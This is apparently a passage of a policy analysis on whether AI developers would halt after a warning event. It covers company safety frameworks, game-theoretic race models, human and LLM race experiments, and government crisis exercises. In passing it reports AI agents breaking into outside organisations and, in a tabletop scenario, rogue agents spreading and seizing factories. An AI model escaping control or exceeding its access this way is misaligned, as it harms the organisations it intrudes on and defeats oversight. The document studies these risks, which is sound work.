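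When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one, but Astra reached the Critical level before the update. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18, 11 days after it had warned that Astra might be at that level (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). On September 1, it said that Astra had reached the Critical level and that it would soon release the model widely, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). It released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

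OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise to halt until it had specified suitable safeguards, because it halted some of the Astra work and specified some safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the standard after the model had arrived, and then judged for itself whether it had met that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already criticized the Critical level for hacking as sounding extremely high, and the framework as very unclear about how much assurance OpenAI would demand of its safeguards against misuse.

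The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decisions under the framework, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Company leaders appoint a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI employees to make recommendations, but the chief executive can decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. So unless the board steps in, the person responsible for the company's growth also decides whether to restart.

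If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit OpenAI, but they would still let it continue building with safeguards only slightly stronger than a reckless rival's. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its ordinary assessments, so a rival can influence the result even if OpenAI never uses the exception.

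The same duty to halt applies to AI that improves AI. A model is Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". The intern sounds closer to the High level, which OpenAI compares to giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. A halt at the Critical level would be harder to accept than the one over Astra's hacking skills, because the company would be stopping the model that was speeding up the rest of its research.

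OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until it has reduced that risk. This rule mainly covers release, and OpenAI again judges which risks are acceptable. The company has acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks.

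### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This commitment is closer to 1(d) than most company policies are, because it covers development and applies to several rivals at once.

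The extreme case arises only if a company cannot apply safeguards that keep the risks below its threshold. After an escape, there is nearly always something to repair, and the company itself judges whether the repair is good enough. None of the signatories has announced that it reached this point in 2026, even though several of their models had broken into other organisations. The commitments are voluntary and no outside body can enforce them. They make no exception for a rival's behaviour, but a company can get much the same result by choosing a higher threshold. Moonshot and Alibaba were not among the sixteen.

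### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise to stop, a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran the company's ability to keep them safe. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant.

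Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead" wouldn't help anyone. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also pointed out that governments had been slow to act, that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements by itself.

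The old promise had exceptions too. Since 2024, the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. One can therefore defend the change as more honest, because Anthropic stopped making a promise it would probably not have kept under pressure. Outsiders can also plan better when they know the real conditions.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't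 all have wanted Anthropic to stop, but they agreed that its actions didn't match its warnings.

The critics have a good point about timing. A promise to stop matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models were becoming much more capable and valuable. Two months later, a Claude model broke into an outside organisation for the first time. The old policy might not have required a pause even then, because it based pauses on capabilities and safeguards rather than on incidents. But people could at least have held Anthropic to it. They now depend on Anthropic's risk reports, and METR found that the August report understated how much the company's development had accelerated.

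| Promise | When the company must stop | Who decides | Who can waive or change it | Does a rival's conduct release the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | When a model reaches the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive, with advice from employees | The chief executive, though the board can reverse the decision | Partly: OpenAI may lower its safeguards but must keep them stronger than the rival's |
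| Seoul commitments | When no safeguards can keep the risks below the company's own threshold | Each company | Each company, since nobody enforces the commitments | No |
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | When capabilities outran its safeguards | Anthropic's leaders | Anthropic's board | Partly: Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | When Anthropic believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic's leaders | Anthropic's board | Yes: the promise doesn't apply if a rival is level or ahead |

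OpenAI's promise probably helped start the August slowdown, because the company had defined the Critical level in advance. The promise had much less influence on how long it lasted, because OpenAI could decide for itself when its safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic's current promise has a different weakness. It applies only to a developer that is clearly ahead, and Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If they all adopted Anthropic's rule and three of them were about level after a shutdown event, each could honestly say it wasn't clearly ahead, and all three could carry on without breaking the promise.

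## Is it rational to keep racing after a warning?

A developer that keeps racing after a shutdown event may be reckless, or racing may be its best option because it expects its rivals to continue. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish these cases. Its main tool is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If it is an equilibrium for every developer to race, each acts rationally by racing when the others do, even if all of them would be better off stopping.

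Developers may learn from a shutdown event that a disaster would be worse, or is more likely, than they thought. In some models, neither kind of information makes them more careful, although one would expect both to.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) began this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice*, a model in which several teams skimp on safety to be the first to build a powerful AI. They found that the danger can grow with the number of teams, the hostility between them and, more surprisingly, how much the teams know about one another.

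### When the size of the disaster cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) gives the most pessimistic answer. It models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of thinking that people can. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, but if the AI turns out to be misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe.

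A simplified example, which leaves out the cost of deploying, shows what follows. Suppose the AI has a 0.8 chance of being safe, the prize is worth 100 to the leader and nothing to the follower, and a catastrophe costs each of them 1,000. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120

Follower: 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Leading has a negative expected payoff, but following is worse by 80. If a shutdown event then convinces both rivals that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000, the leader expects −1,920 and the follower −2,000, so leading is still better by 80. The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so the expected loss is the same either way and cancels out. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

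Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which a player deploys at an expected loss because following would be even worse. In the example, the leader breaks even at a prize of 250, so a prize of 100 lies in the region. Raising the loss to 10,000 raises the break-even prize to 2,500, which widens the region without slowing any player down.

A nuclear standoff differs from an AI race because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The damage from a war is then a reason only against striking, so the more destructive the war would be, the less attractive a first strike is.

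News that a disaster is more likely has more effect in this model. Suppose deploying reduces the leader's payoff by 40. With a 0.8 chance of success, the expected prize is 80, so leading beats following by 40. If the shutdown event lowers both rivals' estimate to 0.3, the expected prize falls to 30, and leading is worse than following by 10. The harm from a catastrophe still cancels out when comparing the two options, so neither rival wants to go first only because the expected prize is now smaller than the loss from deploying.

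A warning can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AI would be safer. If a developer gives itself a 0.8 chance of success and its rival 0.7, letting the rival lead means an expected loss of 300, and leading is better by 180, again leaving out the cost of deploying. If the loss rises to 10,000, the advantage of leading grows to 1,080. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. It formalizes the belief that careful developers should stay in front, and it is strongest for the developer who is most worried.

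### What changes if stopping lowers the risk

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that waiting doesn't change the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose instead that when one developer stops, the chance falls from 0.2 to 0.1, perhaps because its rival feels less hurried. Stopping and following now yields −100, while racing and leading still yields −120, so stopping is better. The size of the disaster also matters again. At a loss of 10,000, stopping is better by 920, and racing is better only if the loss is below 800.

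The assumption looks too strong given Tan's own description of safety research. In the model, developers are more likely to succeed the longer they spend on safety before deploying, so both players would be safer if both waited. But the cancellation comes from comparing the leader with the follower at the moment of deployment, which leaves out the case where neither has deployed yet. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each player should take the other's acceleration as given.

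*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each either develop AGI at a baseline rate or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c. Suppose the first country to get AGI gains 100 and the other gains nothing, and a country that stays at the baseline rate while the other accelerates has a 20% chance of being first. Each country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

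| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 50 | 20 − c |
| Country accelerates | 80 − c | 50 − c |

If the rival accelerates, c appears in both of the country's payoffs and cancels, as in Tan's model, so accelerating is better by 30 however terrible the disaster. But if the rival holds back, the country incurs c only by accelerating, so holding back is better whenever c is above 30. Tan's result therefore applies only to the column of the table where the rival accelerates.

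Write A for the value of being first, B for the value of being second, and x for the chance that a country which holds back alone still gets there first. Holding back together is an equilibrium if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back. If c is smaller than this gain, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to hold back together. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other.

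So a warning that raises c from 20 to 40 would make an agreement to hold back stable, whether c rises because disaster would be worse or because it is more likely. But no warning, however dire, gives a country a reason to hold back alone. Two countries that already expect each other to accelerate will therefore rationally keep accelerating.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that earn money from ordinary AI while working towards AGI. Suppose a country that accelerates alone earns 2 more in each period than it would if both held back, and there is a 90% chance that nobody reaches AGI in a given period. If each country sticks to one strategy throughout, holding back together is stable only when c is above 48, rather than 30. Developers that make money from every new model therefore need a stronger warning before they can agree to slow down.

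In this model, holding back still means developing AGI, only more slowly. The forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simpler model in which nobody builds anything if both sides pause. A mutual pause is then stable when the chance of disaster is above W / (W + L), where W is the gain from winning and L is the loss from a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A shutdown event that raised everyone's estimate from 5% to 15% would make a pause stable in the first case. In the second case, a pause would already have been stable at 5%.

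One reader objected that powerful people may not weigh the outcomes this way. For an individual leader, superintelligence could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age, which makes W much larger. Such a leader would need a far more alarming warning to stop racing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about states. A state might race because superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage, but the prospect of that advantage also means that a race raises the risk of war between great powers. They call this a trust dilemma, because a state that puts survival first would rather cooperate if it could trust its rival. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that accumulating risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

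### Two states, one of them ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence in which each of two states chooses to pause or race. It was published in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the model, a state that pauses and still wins does so safely, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. For both states, the harm from a catastrophe is C times the value of a safe win.

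Suppose that the states are level, that the winner takes everything, and that racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas then give three possibilities:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state should race whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each should pause if the other pauses and race if it races.
- If C is above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races.

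This allows for a disaster bad enough to make a state stop alone, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues rule out. A lone pause slightly lowers the chance of catastrophe, from 15% when both states race to about 12%, because the paused state might still win. That small reduction is worth the sacrifice only if the disaster is very severe.

The warning could also show that racing is more dangerous than previously thought. If a shutdown event doubles the estimated risk from 15% to 30%, and the advantage in speed stays the same, the value of C above which a state would pause with its rival falls from 1.6 to 0.3, and the value above which it would pause alone falls from 8.9 to 3.1. A state that estimates C at 5 would then pause alone, although before the warning it would have paused only with its rival.

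The results are less encouraging when one state is ahead. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is above 1.4, the front-runner should pause even if the laggard races, because it will probably still win. The laggard should race against a paused front-runner unless C is above 3.6, since racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. At C = 2, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

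The developer with the most capable system will probably see the first shutdown event, and it has the most reason to take the warning seriously. The developers behind it have the most to gain by ignoring the warning, and this is a serious problem for a plan based on shutdown events.

In this model, a pause also removes all risk of catastrophe, which makes it safer than a pause could be in practice. The claim that a moratorium may be closer than people assume rests on open letters, opinion polls and government summits, mostly from 2023 to 2025. These show that concern grew, but not whether any government puts C above 1.6 or 8.9.

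### Racing and pacing

Real developers can change speed at any time and respond to their rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capabilities grow at that speed. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a constant speed g. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the chance of disaster per unit of time, so a hazard of 0.05 a year means roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year.

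When both firms race, they develop at full speed, and when both pace, they advance together as the threshold rises. A firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's lowers them at a rate β, so profits grow at α − β if both race. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Take a constant hazard above the threshold, profit growth (α − β) of 0.10 a year, a safety speed of 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.15. For firms that start level at the threshold, the value of each course, as a multiple of a year's current profit, is

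Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

Both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.05 + λ)

Racing gives the firms an extra 5% of growth a year but exposes them to the hazard. Racing and joint pacing leave them equally well off when the hazard is 0.05, and joint pacing leaves them better off when it is higher.

This comparison shows what would be good for the firms as a pair, but each firm chooses for itself. For that, Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs, which in the constant-hazard case are:

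- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain permanent pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing no longer is.

The lower cutoff is also 0.05 here, because a firm can always race and won't accept a pacing arrangement worth less than the racing payoff. The upper cutoff depends only on α. It is 0.15 when α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, but 0.06 when α is 0.12 and β is 0.02, although profits grow by 0.10 in both cases when both firms race. A leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its own growth, so when α is larger, it needs a larger hazard to justify slowing down.

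| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium when α = 0.30 and β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | Racing |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing |

If a shutdown event raises the estimated hazard from 0.02 to 0.08, pacing becomes possible but is not guaranteed. Firms that were racing before the warning can rationally keep racing, because neither gains by slowing down alone. Racing would stop being an equilibrium only after a much more alarming event that raised the estimate to 0.20.

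A shutdown event may also show that safety research is slower than people thought. If the safety speed is 0.2 instead of 0.5, pacing firms grow more slowly, and the lower cutoff rises to 0.08. If a warning raised the estimated hazard from 0.04 to 0.07 but also revealed this slower progress, the firms would keep racing.

If the firms discover that they are already far past the threshold, the warning may have come too late to give them an incentive to stop. In this model, existing capabilities remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.10 and the original safety speed, the firms do better to pause if catching up takes less than about 3.2 years. If it takes longer, they do better to race and accept the risk.

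### Models that rivals can't see

Firms keep pacing themselves because one that sprints ahead can expect its rival to race as well, and it then faces the hazard without gaining much of a lead. But developers now train models long before releasing them, so a rival may not notice a sprint until it is well advanced.

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. If one firm secretly races for the length of the delay, L, while its rival paces, it builds a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then races too but can't close the gap, so the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens. With α at 0.30, β at 0.20 and the other numbers as before, pacing can be sustained with a delay of up to about 1 year if the hazard is 0.06, and up to 5.8 years if it is 0.10. If the hazard is 0.15 or more, pacing can be sustained with any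 delay.

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is moderate, and a frightening shutdown event can partly offset that damage. When the danger is below the lower cutoff of 0.05, firms won't pace even if they can see everything, so openness alone is not enough.

This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose once and can't react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting too, so firms are less tempted to cheat when they can see each other's progress.

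### Stopping for good

Pacing firms keep building stronger systems, so even the best outcome in that model violates assumption 1(d), which Conitzer's proof relies on. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), comes closer to satisfying it. In its model, a firm develops the technology at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart. Only development creates risk, so the risk ends when both firms have stopped. The firms continue to earn money from what they have already built.

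Suppose α is 0.30 and β is 0.20 again, and the hazard starts at 0.05 a year and grows by about 65% a year. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop once the hazard reaches α, which takes about 3.6 years. Before then, a firm whose rival had stopped would gain more by continuing alone than it would lose from the risk. After that, the risk would outweigh the gain, so either firm can stop, confident that its rival will follow.

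Here a warning makes the firms stop sooner. If the hazard turns out to be twice as high as they thought, they stop after 2.2 years. But both would be better off if they stopped together as soon as the hazard reached α − β, or 0.10, which happens after 1.4 years on the old estimate and immediately on the new one. So the firms continue for 2.2 years too long with or without the warning.

A permanent stop needs a hazard of 0.30, whereas pacing became possible at 0.05. This is partly because pacing firms keep half of their growth, and partly because they can punish a cheat by racing again. A firm that has stopped for good can no longer make that threat, so the permanence that Conitzer's theorem requires makes it harder for rivals to hold each other to a stop.

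Slow news makes stopping harder too. If a firm that stops has to wait for its rival to notice, it loses ground while the danger continues. For a constant hazard above α, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (rα)

Firms can tolerate a longer wait for news when the warning is worse. With a discount rate of 0.15, they can tolerate a wait of 6.7 years at a hazard of 0.40 and 11 years at a hazard of 0.60.

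Firms also have to trust each other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that fear their rival will never stop, whatever it sees. If news takes a year on average to arrive and the hazard is 0.40, a firm does better to stop first than to race forever if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that its rival would follow. At a hazard of 0.60, a 17% chance is enough. If firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

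Faster news doesn't always help when trust is limited, because a firm may prefer to wait and see whether its rival stops. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can still stop together if news is slow, but once the average delay falls below about 2.3 time units, each would rather wait for confirmation, and the joint stop fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is under about 0.56 units.

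### Which assumptions fit 2026?

Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything doesn't fit the AI market of 2026, where OpenAI and Anthropic both grew quickly and neither stayed ahead for long. If the follower received 40% of the prize in the earlier example, the advantage of leading would fall from 80 to 16, and a modest loss from deploying would remove the reason to hurry. Tan would reply that AGI will be different because it will bring military and economic dominance. Nobody can check this yet, but a developer who believes it could act on it even if it's wrong.

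Tan's assumption that stopping doesn't lower the risk looks more realistic, since OpenAI's pauses led no rival to halt. But those pauses were so short that rivals had little reason to follow. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm stops when it can see that its rival has stopped and knows that the stop is permanent, and no developer has tried a stop of that kind.

Tan also points out that the US-China race accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of catastrophe. This fits the cancellation effect, but it also fits the simpler explanation that AI was getting better and more profitable. The events of 2026 don't clearly support the prediction that warnings speed up a race.

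Some developers have described preferences that fit a coordination game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." In a prisoner's dilemma, he would do better to keep building while the others paused. Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer a joint pause, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. His answer is weaker evidence of a coordination game, because people in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a race. By November, Amodei opposed a general pause, and Mark Zuckerberg had rejected even a coordinated slowdown.

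The hidden capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's September model are realistic, since rivals could not see Anthropic's unreleased AI models or the redacted evidence of its acceleration.

That acceleration also weakens the case for pacing. Suppose AI doubles the speed at which developers can improve their models but does not speed up safety research. In the earlier example, profits would grow at 0.20 a year if both firms race, but still at 0.05 if both pace. Joint pacing would then be more profitable only if the hazard exceeded 0.15, three times the old threshold. If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, the threshold would only double, to 0.10.

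All the worked examples involve two players, but at least seven developers were competing near the frontier in 2026. With perfect visibility, Fudenberg and Koh's argument for a joint stop extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops knows the rest will see it. A stop that relies on trust is harder to extend to more firms. If OpenAI thought that each of six rivals had an independent 80% chance of following it, the chance that all six would follow would be only 26%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed, and that once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI.

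A developer's choice also depends on what it thinks it would lose. The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers care only about profits, so human extinction is no worse for them than bankruptcy. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade works out at a little over 1% a year. In the pacing example, firms that cared only about profits would race at that level of risk, because it is below the lower cutoff of 5%. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would slow down sooner if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Leaders who mean what they say about extinction should therefore be more willing to stop than these models predict, unless they think a rival would cause extinction anyway.

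Finally, the basic versions of these models assume that everyone interprets a warning the same way. Amodei and Meta, for example, drew very different lessons from the break-ins of 2026. Suppose that, in Abraham and colleagues' table, a shutdown event convinces one country that c is 40, while the other still thinks it is 20. The unconvinced country accelerates whatever its rival does. The alarmed country can foresee this, and so does better by accelerating too.

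## How have people behaved in race experiments and past moratoria?

The models of a race assume that players work out their best option and take it. Real people copy one another, misjudge risks and sometimes show more restraint than the models predict. There seems to be no experiment on what people do after an AI shuts itself down. The nearest evidence comes from volunteers who played a race game for small sums, officials who rehearsed an AI crisis, and scientists and governments that once halted their own dangerous work.

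### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked online volunteers to play rival companies in a technology race, each against one anonymous opponent. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it forward one and a half.

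Players also earned points each round. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

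Once the race ended, a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The loser did not face this risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

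Under these rules, a race lasts nine rounds on average. The table gives expected earnings, in points, for a nine-round race between players who make the same choice every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe player against a Safe one | Safe player against an Unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

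When the maximum risk is 10%, choosing Unsafe gives a higher expected score whatever the opponent does. At 60% or 90%, players who stick to one choice do best by matching their opponent, as in the coordination games of the formal models. But an opponent can easily exploit a player who always chooses Safe, because one Unsafe round is enough to finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once in a nine-round race against such an opponent faces only a 10% risk and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. A tiny lead is worth far more in this game than it was in the AI market of 2026.

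Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58.4% of the time. The share was 64.0% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at a 90% risk than at 60%, but participants weren't. A gambling task meant to measure each person's taste for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first volunteers behaved, and its higher share of Unsafe choices was only just statistically significant. People therefore seem to have distinguished a 10% risk from the higher ones, but not 60% from 90%. The cancellation effect behind Tan's prediction about warnings can't explain this, because that effect requires a catastrophe that both rivals suffer.

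The opponent's last move had a bigger effect. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same in the next round were about 2.4 times as high as after a Safe move. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. This result is less secure than it looks, because the researchers searched for such patterns only after their predictions had failed. The effect was also smaller, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in another analysis that allowed for some pairs of players being more reckless than others throughout.

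The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. But once the researchers took the previous round into account, being behind made players more likely to choose Unsafe mainly when both had just chosen Safe. Each step by which a player trailed then raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, and this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being behind if anything made that player less likely to choose Unsafe again.

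People who began with Unsafe tended to choose it again later. This experiment cannot show whether the first move influenced later choices or just revealed who was reckless.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the copying was strong, the most successful strategy depended on the risk:

- At 10%, it was to choose Unsafe every time.
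- At 60%, it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move.
- At 90%, it was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's last move.

The simulation matched the volunteers' behaviour best when copying was weak and random changes of strategy were fairly common. People's behaviour had some of this structure but was much noisier.

If players do follow their opponents, restraint can spread as well as recklessness. A developer that holds back makes it easier for its rival to hold back, provided the rival can see it. OpenAI's rivals carried on through its pauses in 2026, and in this game a careful player is most likely to stop being careful when an opponent responds that way.

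### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the game to seven AI models and added races with three to five players. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on this study too.

The researchers first tested whether the models understood the game, using 41 short questions about the rules, the scores and the state of the race. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Supplying the correct arithmetic or changing the labels a model used for its answers could change how it played, even though the rules stayed the same.

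The models had no common strategy. Two models that chose Unsafe about equally often could react quite differently to the level of risk, an opponent's move or falling behind. Adding players didn't make the models steadily more or less reckless, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the scoring changes with the number of players. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 point a round in a race of two but loses 0.2 points a round in a race of five.

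Pham and colleagues don't treat the models as substitutes for human volunteers, and their results support that choice, because a model's apparent caution may come from a mistake about the score or from the wording of the question. The same problem would arise if a company asked an AI to help it decide whether to restart after a shutdown.

### What a private risk leaves out

In this game, a volunteer's risk of a setback depended only on their own choices, so one who chose Safe every time faced none. A developer that stops building stronger AI is still at risk from its rivals' systems.

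A shared danger could make people more careful, out of concern for others or in the hope that their restraint will encourage their opponent's. It could also make them less careful, since stopping alone would no longer keep them safe. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger, so the 58.4% figure doesn't indicate how often people would risk everyone's lives.

The game also includes no warning. A setback can happen only after the last round, so no player ever has to choose whether to continue after something goes wrong. Even the Safe option moves a company forward by a full step, so it resembles pacing, and no player can choose to stop as Conitzer's assumption 1(d) requires.

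The experiment is better evidence for the more modest claim that people will knowingly take risks. The volunteers chose the riskier option more often than not, even though it was plainly labelled and they could see their own risk on the screen. They were playing for a £2 prize and could not talk to their opponents or make promises. Executives have far more to gain and lose, but they can negotiate, and lawyers, employees and regulators can restrain them. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing whether openness, commitments or a coordinated slowdown would interrupt the spread of Unsafe choices. Those experiments would provide better evidence about a real stop.

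### Officials in a simulated crisis

Tabletop exercises use people with more relevant experience. A facilitator describes an emergency, and participants playing ministers or senior advisers discuss what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four such exercises that the research organisation RAND ran from spring 2025. The participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

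The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants didn't know who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents were acting on their own, spreading around the world and taking over factories.

In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down the infected systems. They doubted the government could do this, because it didn't know which systems were vulnerable and would need help from the companies that made and ran them. They also wanted to work with China against the rogue agents, a reversal for anyone who had suspected China of the attack a week earlier and favoured a military response.

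Shutting down infected machines is different from stopping the development of stronger AI. Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants wanted to stop development, and none of the plans and capabilities they list would stop it. In every exercise, at least some participants saw an AI disaster as a reason to build more AI, and wanted a plan for developing defensive AI quickly so that the country could protect itself from the next attack.

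*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members. In the scenario, their government had funded and publicly backed an AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals then used for cyberattacks. The paper reports that acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and turning against a national asset. The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they had to depend on what its developer told them.

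In the second part, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. Any influence the government had over its own developer was then of little use. Shamir and colleagues don't report how many officials wanted to halt either model.

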